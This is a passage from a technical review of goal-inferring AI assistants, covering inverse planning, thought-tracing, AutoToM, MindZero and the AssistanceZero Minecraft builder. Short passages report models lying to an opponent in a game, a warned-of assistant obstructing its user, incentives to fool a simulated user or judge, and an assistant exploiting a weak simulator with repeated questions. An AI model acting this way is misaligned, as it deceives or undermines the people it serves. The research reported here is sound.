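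The language model was a smaller part of the computation. CLIPS sent each sentence to an online service once, with all the commands in a single batch. The researchers chose models not tuned to follow instructions, because tuned models tend to put too much probability on one answer. For the gem game they used a 6.7-billion-parameter model that OpenAI withdrew in January 2024, so nobody can now reproduce those results exactly.

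CLIPS's other limit is that it never plans to gain information. A human helper who thought there was a 30% chance of a fourth guest might ask how many people are coming. CLIPS cannot, and its designers list such questions as future work. NUS Computing's *From Frustrated Commands to Cooperative Partners* (2025), an article from Zhi-Xuan's university, mistakenly describes CLIPS as able to ask for clarification. It also gives the system's accuracy as nearly 97%, which is the figure for choosing help in the gem game, not for identifying the goal. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' 2026 assistant does ask questions.

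### Guessing what someone is thinking

*CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026), which compares methods for recognising intent, describes hand-written lists of goals as a limitation of Bayesian approaches because the lists restrict what a person can ask for in ordinary language. It presents CLIPS as part of a move away from such lists, although the designers of CLIPS still listed every goal.

*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025), which Zhi-Xuan co-wrote, went further with a method called thought-tracing, which has no planner or list of goals. The method takes a story and keeps four guesses, in plain English, about what one character is thinking. At each step, a language model works out what the character could see and revises each guess. It then rates how likely the character's next action would be if that guess were true, on a six-option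 scale from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". The program turns the ratings into weights and resamples the guesses much as SIPS does. If the guesses have become too similar, the language model paraphrases them.

Thought-tracing borrows the structure of particle filtering but only part of Bayes' rule. Unlike open-ended SIPS, it does not divide each guess's weight by the probability of proposing that guess. In the published formula, the latest rating also replaces the old weight instead of multiplying it. Suppose two guesses start with equal weight, and three actions in a row each get a 90% rating under the first guess and 50% under the second. Bayes' rule would give the first guess a probability of 0.85 after all three. The formula gives it 0.64 after the first action and stays there, unless resampling or the wording of the guesses carries the earlier evidence forward.

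Kim and colleagues tested thought-tracing on four sets of questions about what characters in stories and conversations believe or want. On one set, it raised the score of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, from 59.5% to 76%, while OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored at most 73%. On another set, about a person searching a home for an object, o1 scored up to 76.5%, compared with 69% for GPT-4o with thought-tracing and a further round of reasoning.

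For an assistant, the separate scores for beliefs and goals in the home search matter more than the average. Thought-tracing alone improved the answers about what the person believed for all four language models that Kim and colleagues paired it with, but it lowered all four models' scores on what the person wanted. Those goal scores fell from 42.9% to 27.6% for Llama 3.3, but by only two percentage points for GPT-4o. When someone kept passing the same object, the language models tended to infer that the person was looking for it. An inverse planner would infer the opposite, because a person who wanted the object would have picked it up.

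Removing the weights, the part of the method that resembles Bayes' rule, lowered GPT-4o's scores by about four points on two sets of questions and made no difference on a third. Removing the step that works out what the character could see lowered them by 7 to 17 points, so most of the benefit came from that step.

Kim and colleagues report that on the home-search questions their method produced less than half as much text as DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model. This comparison excludes the text the models read. If the program extends and rates each guess in a separate request, a story with ten actions takes 80 requests, and the language model has to reread the story so far each time.

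### Writing the human model itself

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) has a language model decide what the model of the human should contain, whereas thought-tracing always follows the same steps. The program starts with the few hidden variables that seem necessary to answer a question, such as a belief or a goal. The language model proposes a few values for each variable and estimates every probability that connects them. The program then applies Bayes' rule in full to these estimates. If the answer is still too uncertain, the program adds another variable or an earlier action, as long as the gain in certainty outweighs a penalty for complexity.

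In one story, a florist named Kavya has seen fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them, and she then begins to arrange them in a bouquet. The program estimates whether she believes the roses are still fresh. Its first model contains the state of the roses, what Kavya observed and what she believes. It gives both possibilities a probability of 0.5, because it has no information about whether she saw the damage. The program therefore adds her goal and her action to the model. If, for illustration, she would use the roses with probability 0.9 when she believed they were fresh and 0.1 when she believed they were damaged, the probability that she believes they are fresh rises to 0.9.

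AutoToM averaged 80.9% over five sets of questions and GPT-4o alone averaged 63.4%, although GPT-4o also supplied all of AutoToM's estimates. When the researchers specified the variables by hand, the score was 82.7%, so the language model chose them almost as well as the researchers did. This is the best evidence so far that a program can do part of the modelling work that took Microsoft's experts months. However, an assistant in a kitchen has to decide which mental state to infer, while the benchmark questions specify it.

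The number of estimates AutoToM needs from its language model depends on how many values it considers. With four possible goals and four possible beliefs, the language model has to estimate the probability of an action for 16 pairs. Four possibilities for what the person saw add another 16 estimates, one for each pairing of an observation with a belief. Each earlier action that the program includes adds more. The program discards unlikely values early, and without this step it used 53% more text for about the same accuracy. Zhang and colleagues still consider the number of requests a problem for anyone with limited computing resources. They also found that the language model's estimates could be inaccurate when several values were similar. A finer list of goals would make such cases more common.

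### Moving Bayes' rule into training

An assistant needs a new estimate after every action, and neither of these methods is well suited to that. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a small vision-language model to produce, in one pass, several guesses about a person's goal and a probability for each. This is amortisation, as in the driving system that learned to infer other drivers' objectives.

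Nobody had to label the training examples with the person's true goal. The model earned a reward for guesses that explained the person's actions. If q is the probability it gives to a guess m, the reward is:

[sum over m of q × log(P(actions | m) × P(m))] − [sum over m of q × log q]

The first part favours guesses that are plausible and make the observed actions likely. The second favours spreading the probability over several guesses. In the kitchen example, after the person fetches the kettle, a model that is certain of tea gets a reward of −0.82, and one that gives tea and coffee 0.5 each gets −0.41. The best possible reward, −0.37, comes from giving tea a probability of 0.638, the same probability Bayes' rule gives.

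Bayes' rule determines what the trained model learns, but the model doesn't apply the rule while it is helping. During training, a planner supplied the probabilities of the human's actions in a grid game, and a language model supplied them in a simulated household. Any error in these models of human behavior, such as treating a habit as a deliberate choice, passes into the trained model.

Zhang and colleagues report that MindZero was significantly more accurate and more efficient than methods that do the Bayesian calculation while helping. In a study, it also helped human users in real time. They write that language models alone were insufficient for these tasks, but they aimed to improve small models that can respond quickly, so the result doesn't show what a large model can do alone.

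The assistant may also use its guesses poorly. Zhang and colleagues' formula for choosing help mixes the best actions for each goal in proportion to the goal's probability. In the problem with two red doors, an assistant following this rule opened the riskier door 66% of the time, whereas one that averaged the costs avoided the risk.

### Language models on their own

Zhi-Xuan's 2025 grant proposal justified the rational approach partly on the grounds that language models are unreliable at planning. An article from NUS Computing added that large language models don't reason about goals and "don't ask when they're unsure". The comparisons supporting CLIPS, thought-tracing and AutoToM all used models released by early 2025.

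*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested 28 language models released since May 2024 with a game that required them to act on what others knew. The game describes people entering and leaving a room while someone moves objects between a bag, a box and a basket. One person will have to name a container's contents, and a correct answer earns that person's team a point. Before that, the model can tell someone a fact or ask for one, with a half-point penalty, or do nothing. It should tell a teammate who has missed a change, stay silent if the teammate already knows, and ask if it has to answer and may have missed something itself. Asking is worthwhile only when the model's chance of answering correctly unaided is below one half, so the game includes a simple value-of-information problem.

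The results depended on whether the models could write out their reasoning first. Without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any task. The most recent models matched people at judging what others knew, but even they did not do notably better than chance at recognising their own ignorance. When models could reason in writing, the best ones were nearly perfect on every task, including knowing when to ask. The human comparison group was only ten people, recruited from online groups interested in AI alignment, but near-perfect scores are meaningful without a precise human baseline.

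In Kim and colleagues' tests, o1 answered at least 96% of questions correctly when a character had a false belief, but under half when the character's belief was true. It seemed to look for a misunderstanding where there was none. In Ackerman's game, reasoning helped most in this kind of case, by stopping models from telling teammates what they already knew.

The premise that current language models cannot track what people know, or recognise when they need to ask, no longer holds in general. It still holds for models that must answer immediately, which matters for assistants because a long chain of reasoning is too slow for a robot arm that makes 50 decisions a second. The ability to track what people know can also be used to deceive them, and some reasoning models gave up half a point to lie to an opponent, though nothing had suggested that they should.

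Inferring what a user wants from a few actions and a vague request is a different task from knowing that a teammate missed a change. The game has one correct action in each case, and Ackerman scored the action, not a stated probability. A model could choose correctly every time and still be badly calibrated, with stated confidence that doesn't match how often it is right. The kitchen assistant needs calibrated probabilities to decide whether a probability of 0.638 is high enough to act on.

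*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether the same language model helps better when it is given an explicit belief. A person and a robot arm built a structure from nine coloured pieces. Each had a private picture of how the structure should look from their own side, and they could talk as they worked. For each picture the person might have, a language model predicted what the person would do and compared the prediction with what they had done. The robot used the results to update its belief by Bayes' rule. The robot didn't have to solve a planning problem for every possible goal, though the number of predictions still grows with the number of goals.

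Language models also planned the robot's moves, and a short conventional program checked each one. If a piece would overlap another or had no support, the program rejected the move and returned the reason, and the language model tried again. This kind of check doesn't catch moves that are possible but poor, so it addresses only part of Zhi-Xuan's objection about planning.

People needed fewer steps and trusted the robot more afterwards with the full system than with the same language-model system without the explicit belief. The full system also did better than a policy trained in advance by reinforcement learning. This was a pilot study with five participants, all graduate students. A stronger language model might also benefit less from the extra structure.

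## AssistanceZero and the Minecraft building assistant

The robot arm in Mangalindan and colleagues' pilot study helped a person arrange nine coloured pieces. Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant has a much larger task, helping someone build a house in Minecraft, a block-building video game. The assistant isn't shown what the house should look like. Their method, AssistanceZero, does most of its computation during training, so a neural network can quickly estimate the goal and choose an action while the person plays.

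### A house the assistant has not seen

The researchers wrote a simplified version of Minecraft that runs about 100 times as fast as the original. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten types of block, counting air. At each step, the person and the assistant can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. There are over 20,000 actions, of which 12,100 place or break blocks. Most of the rest hand blocks to the other player, which matters only in a version where blocks are scarce. Players have a limited reach, so most actions are impossible at any given moment.

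The two players share the reward, as in any assistance game. An action scores 1 if it brings the grid one step closer to the finished house and −1 if it takes it one step further away. Placing the wrong type of block where another type belongs scores 0. The players cannot talk, so the assistant has to work out the goal from what the person builds and breaks.

Laidlaw and colleagues put the number of possible goals at over 10⁴⁰⁰, but that counts possible arrangements of blocks, nearly all of which would look like rubble. The actual goals are houses that people built for an earlier study, with floors, walls and roofs that a network can learn to predict. The researchers held some houses out of training for testing. The assistant can give some help with little information about the goal, such as digging out the foundation once the person has marked its outline, but it needs a lot to add the final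 decorations.

### Why ordinary reinforcement learning did almost nothing

The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning. PPO trains a network by trial and error, making actions more likely when they lead to more reward than expected. It has no separate step for working out the person's goal. A program that imitates human players stood in for the person.

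Early in training, the assistant places blocks roughly at random. Suppose 3% of them match the house, 27% are the wrong type and 70% are in positions that should stay empty. The average score is 0.03 − 0.70, or −0.67 per block, while doing nothing scores 0. The network therefore learns to stop building before it has learned anything about houses. The reward is also noisy because it includes points for the person's actions and because even a sensible guess about an unseen house is sometimes wrong.

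Laidlaw and colleagues tried to fix this by rewarding the assistant only for its own actions and adding a training signal for choosing the right type of block. They warn that the first change could be dangerous, because an assistant that earns nothing from the person's work may gain by obstructing the person and doing the work itself. Across the 21 combinations of settings in their detailed comparison, the best assistant built 7.2% of the house, and another did so much damage that its contribution was −14.4%. Also training the PPO network to predict the house did not produce a better assistant.

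### One network with four outputs

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero plans by simulating moves from the current position, which it can do because it knows the rules. In the building game, the assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or which blocks will score. AssistanceZero fills these gaps with a network that reads the history of the game and has four outputs:

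- **Policy:** how promising each of the assistant's actions looks.
- **Value:** how much reward the pair will probably earn from now on.
- **Goal:** the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house.
- **Human action:** the probability of each action the person might take next.

The program plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible futures one simulation at a time. Each simulation works as follows:

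1. Starting from the current situation, pick the assistant action with the highest score, given by the formula below.
2. Draw an action for the person at random from the network's predictions.
3. Work out the new grid, and estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted block types.
4. Repeat these steps until the simulation reaches a situation that is not yet in the tree. Run the network there to get its four outputs.
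5. Use the rewards along the way and the value of the new situation to update the average result of every action in the sequence.

The score in the first step is:

Q(a) + c × π(a) × √(total number of tries) / (1 + tries of a)

Here Q(a) is the action's average result so far, π(a) is the policy output and c is a constant. The second term favours actions that look promising but that the program has seldom tried. Because there are so many possible actions, the program first chooses a kind of action, such as placing a block, and then chooses the location and block type.

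Suppose the next block in a wall is equally likely to be stone or wood. Placing stone now has an expected reward of 0.5, because a correct block scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. If the whole wall is one material and the person is about to place the adjacent block, the assistant can wait one step and be certain of the right type. Placing the block then is worth 0.95 under the discount factor of 0.95 that Laidlaw and colleagues used. The search can find this advantage because the network predicts the goal again after each simulated human action, which makes this belief-space planning. An assistant using the QMDP approximation would also wait here, but it would wait even if the person were about to work on the other side of the house.

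### The training loop

In each round of training, the program plays 256 games at once for 64 steps each, running 100 simulations before every assistant action. It stores what happened and trains the network on a sample of recent play. The policy learns to match the search's choices, and the value learns to match the reward the pair later earned. The other two outputs learn to predict the true house and the person's actual next action. The training program can correct every prediction because it has access to the true house, which the assistant never sees while running.

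The network tended to fit its predictions to the houses it had seen most recently, so the researchers penalised it for moving too far from its earlier goal predictions. In one set of tests, the assistant built 25% of the house with this penalty and 18% without it. Removing the network's memory, so that it could see only the current state of the game, lowered the figure further, to −0.6%, even though the grid showed who had last changed each position.

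The full training took 500 rounds, or about 8.2 million steps (equivalent to some 5,500 games of the maximum length) and about 820 million simulations.

### A belief about each block

A table of 10⁴⁰⁰ probabilities would not fit in any computer. The network instead gives ten probabilities for each of 1,100 positions, or 11,000 numbers. These numbers alone don't show how the blocks depend on each other. Suppose a wall of 20 blocks is equally likely to be all stone or all wood. The network can only assign each block a 0.5 probability of being stone. A program that drew each block separately from these probabilities would produce a wall of a single material about once in 524,000 tries.

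In this game, the omission does not harm the program's estimate of the reward for a single action. The score is a sum over positions, so the expected reward for placing a block depends only on the probabilities at that position. The network can also connect blocks over time, by raising the probability of stone along the whole wall once the person has placed one stone block. In one published example, the assistant built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the others.

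The shortcut would fail if blocks were valuable only in combination. If only a complete 20-block wall in the right material counted, building it in stone would succeed half the time, but multiplying the separate probabilities would give a chance of about one in a million. The value output learns from actual scores, so it might correct some of this error. A list of separate probabilities is also a poor basis for asking a question such as "stone or wood?", because it does not show that one answer would determine the material of all 20 blocks.

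AssistanceZero also has separate outputs for the goal and the human's actions. In an inverse planner, the human model connects the two. AssistanceZero's network has to learn that connection from examples, and its outputs are not guaranteed to obey Bayes' rule.

### Results with a simulated person

Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant with the same imitation-based human model in 1,000 games with unseen houses. Human actions are the times the simulated person placed or broke a block.

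| | House completed | Human actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated person alone | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, first version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search during the game | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

The last row shows that the assistant does just as well when it takes actions directly from the policy output, without searching. Search was necessary to train the policy, but by the end the policy had learned what the search could add, so almost all of the heavy computation took place during training. But the search in these tests used only 20 simulations per action, roughly the most that a GeForce 1080 Ti graphics card could run while keeping up with Minecraft. A much larger search might still have helped.

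### Eight models of the person

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models, all of which could see the goal, to find one that would prepare the assistant for real people. Two learned to build houses efficiently by reinforcement learning, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. The PPO model was also rewarded for varied behaviour, which makes it approximately Boltzmann-rational. Three learned by imitation from recordings of 18 games played by five people. One used the games in which people built alone, another used those in which an experienced player acted as their assistant, and the third used all 18. The last three combined these imitation models with planning, using a method called piKL. It runs a tree search for actions that earn reward and uses the imitation model to steer the search towards actions a person would be likely to take.

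The table shows the reinforcement-learning models and, for the other models, the versions that used all the recordings. Prediction error measures how poorly each model predicted the actions of real people building alone.

| Human model | Prediction error | House built after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
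| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

An error of 1.89 means that the model typically gave the person's action a probability of about 15%. An error of 12.23 means a probability of about one in 200,000, which is worse than guessing evenly among all 20,000 actions. Laidlaw and colleagues take this as evidence against Boltzmann rationality as a model of people. It is strong evidence against the version they trained, but a model that predicts so badly is overconfident, and more noise would have improved its predictions.

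The imitation model predicted individual actions best but built too slowly. A small mistake puts it in a situation that the recordings don't cover, where it is likely to make another. Planning steers it back towards the goal but makes its predictions slightly worse. The researchers adjusted the balance between imitation and planning. After five minutes, the simulated person had built 60% of the house when reward had more weight, much faster than real people, and 36% when imitation did.

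They then trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the others. The assistants trained on piKL models did best overall, and those trained on the two reinforcement-learning models did worst. For the remaining tests, the researchers used the piKL model that was based on all the recordings. This model plans as if the assistant will do nothing, so it doesn't account for people who deliberately show the assistant what they want, and neither does Fern and colleagues' human model.

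### The assistant with real players

With this human model, the assistant reduced the simulated person's actions from 245 to 179 and built 26% of the house. The researchers compared it with a network whose training resembled the first stages of language model training. The network learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict the next action, then learned to copy the experienced human assistant in the recordings. It built only 2.9% of the house, although the researchers tried 540 combinations of settings.

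Sixteen people then took part in a study in which each built the same house five times. The first build was for practice. In the other four, whose order varied, they worked alone, with each of the two programs, and with an expert human assistant. They did not know which assistant they were playing with.

| Assistant | Average helpfulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Trained by imitation | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
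| Human expert | 4.0 |

People placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. This is good evidence that the assistant helps real players with houses it has never seen. No earlier system had done this with so many possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues have published the code and videos of the study, and Gensyn has released an open-source Minecraft demonstration based on the same set-up, described in *Introducing BlockAssist*.

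The comparison between training methods is weaker. The imitation-trained assistant had nine games of expert help to copy, while AssistanceZero had millions of steps of practice with a correct score for every block. The researchers also didn't compare AssistanceZero with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the full method behind most language models. They explain that people usually judge single responses in this method, but over half of an assistant's actions in the game are movements, and nobody could say whether one step to the left was more helpful than one step up. The explanation is reasonable, but it leaves open whether assistance games do better than the method they are supposed to replace.

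The game also provided advantages that most assistants lack. The training program had the true goal and an exact way to score progress towards it. The participants saw the finished house as a transparent blueprint laid over the game, so their goals were precise and never changed, whereas someone designing their own house would often change their mind halfway.

### Whether a learned belief is an explicit model

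While the search is running, AssistanceZero fits the definition of a rational assistant fairly well, because its belief about the goal can be read and it chooses actions by expected reward. If the search is turned off, the goal output can still be read, but the policy output chooses the action without using it. The explicit human model and the calculation of expected reward then influence the assistant's actions only through its earlier training.

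This made no difference to how much the assistant helped in the tests, but it would matter to someone who wanted to change the assistant. A designer using Sequential Inverse Plan Search can add a goal or move a wall and run the program again, whereas AssistanceZero's network would have to be retrained to handle a new type of block or different assumptions about how people behave. A person could also read a correct goal prediction and still see the assistant act in a way that doesn't follow from it.

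### Assistance games for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues end their paper by proposing to train language models in the same way. The person's and the assistant's messages would be the actions, and a written description of a task would be the hidden goal. One language model would play the person, and another, which could see the description, would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. Because the reward would come at the end of the conversation, the assistant could gain by asking a question early. Fooling the simulated person would not help if the judge noticed.

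A group at the same university has since tested something close to this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026). They trained a small language model in conversations of up to five exchanges with a simulated user. Judges given the user's intent scored each conversation, while the assistant received only the messages. The researchers varied only the simulated user, then asked 283 people to compare the resulting assistants.

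An assistant trained with a language model told to play the user won 51% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance. The figure rose to 58% when the simulated user had learned from real people's messages to chatbots. Role-playing models tend to be too cooperative and to write requests that are too orderly. Using a larger model made the simulator that had learned from real messages more useful for training, but did not improve the role-playing simulators. As in Minecraft, the quality of the human model limited the assistant, and the better human model was learned from records of real people's behavior.

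Suh and colleagues also warn that an assistant can learn the biases of the judge that scores it, so they used different judges for their automated tests. A judge may therefore not fully remove the incentive to deceive. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the simulated user, rather than an outside judge, rates each response. Assistants trained on these ratings did better than those trained with a judge and took less computation to train.

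An assistant can also exploit a poorly simulated user. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), an assistant rewarded for gaining information soon learned to keep asking whether the user had anything to add, because the simulator responded by revealing the next part of its goal. The researchers had to train with a stricter simulator. Another remedy is to penalize questions. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), each clarifying question and each word of the answer reduces the reward. The assistant receives the size of both penalties as input, so it can learn to ask more when the penalty for questions is low.

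Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, measured how well language models discover a hidden task through conversation. A simulated user whose task was to buy a particular toy digger might begin with "I need something to keep him busy." After the conversation, the model ranked 15 possible tasks. On average, the 14 models ranked the right task first 22% to 32% of the time, depending on the kind of task, compared with 7% for guessing. In a shopping test with more specific opening requests, people scored 48% and the best model 37%.

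The models were weakest at asking questions. Their median score rose from about 25% to 49.5% when they read conversations that people had conducted. Reinforcement learning raised one small model's score on the vaguest requests from 15.2% to 23.6%. It also reduced the share of cases in which the model was confident and wrong from 53% to 19%, which is arguably more useful in an assistant that has to decide whether to act. Dai and colleagues ran the models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the results may understate what they can do.

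An assistant can also decide when to stop helping without inferring the person's goal. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to write only what is predictable and then hand control back. From programs that people had written, they chose the longest continuation whose combined probability, according to a language model, stayed above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.3 and the next four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the assistant learns to suggest three, because adding the fourth would lower the combined probability to 0.27. In a study with 18 programmers, participants preferred this assistant to a baseline 78% of the time. Ellis and colleagues regard their method as a special case of an assistance game, in which the person's ability to influence what happens next stands in for their unknown reward. The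 assistant suits routine code, but it doesn't help with the decision at which it stops.

### Keeping the belief while helping

Two other projects leave the language model as it is and give it an explicit belief to work with. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, write that nobody had yet applied assistance games to modern language-model agents. They extend the game so that the goal is a changeable, expandable set of statements in ordinary language. Someone might start with "buy cake ingredients" and later add "no dairy". A language model proposes sets of goals, compares them in pairs, and keeps those that win often enough.

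In a test with multiple-choice questions, this method always ranked the right goal first when it was on the list, while simpler prompts did so 56% to 63% of the time. When the language model had to produce the list itself, every method got only about a third of the questions right, and better inference cannot recover a goal that is missing from the list. In shopping, household and coding tasks, at least one version of the method matched or beat assistants that relied on the conversation alone, at a somewhat higher cost. Most of the scores came from a language model acting as judge.

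Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that existing methods for solving assistance games, including AssistanceZero, cannot handle goals and conversations in natural language. Their own assistant needs no training and asks a question only when the benefit outweighs the burden of asking. In simulated cooking tasks, it satisfied 56% of preferences for users it had no examples of and 59% for users it had examples of. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. An assistant that always asked did about six points worse than theirs.

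Extra reasoning did not produce the same result. In a question-answering test, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when set to reason at length, and its answers improved only a little. Ackerman had found that the best reasoning models were nearly perfect at knowing when to ask, but that test used a game in which it was clear what each player needed to know. When a request is vague, the missing information is less obvious, and a model may spend the extra reasoning on answering the wrong question.

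Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their assistant only with language models that simulated users. The assistant's model of the user was different from the one used in the test. People agreed with the simulator's decision to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases. But an assistant that Suh and colleagues produced using role-playing users also scored well in simulation, and people couldn't tell it from the original.
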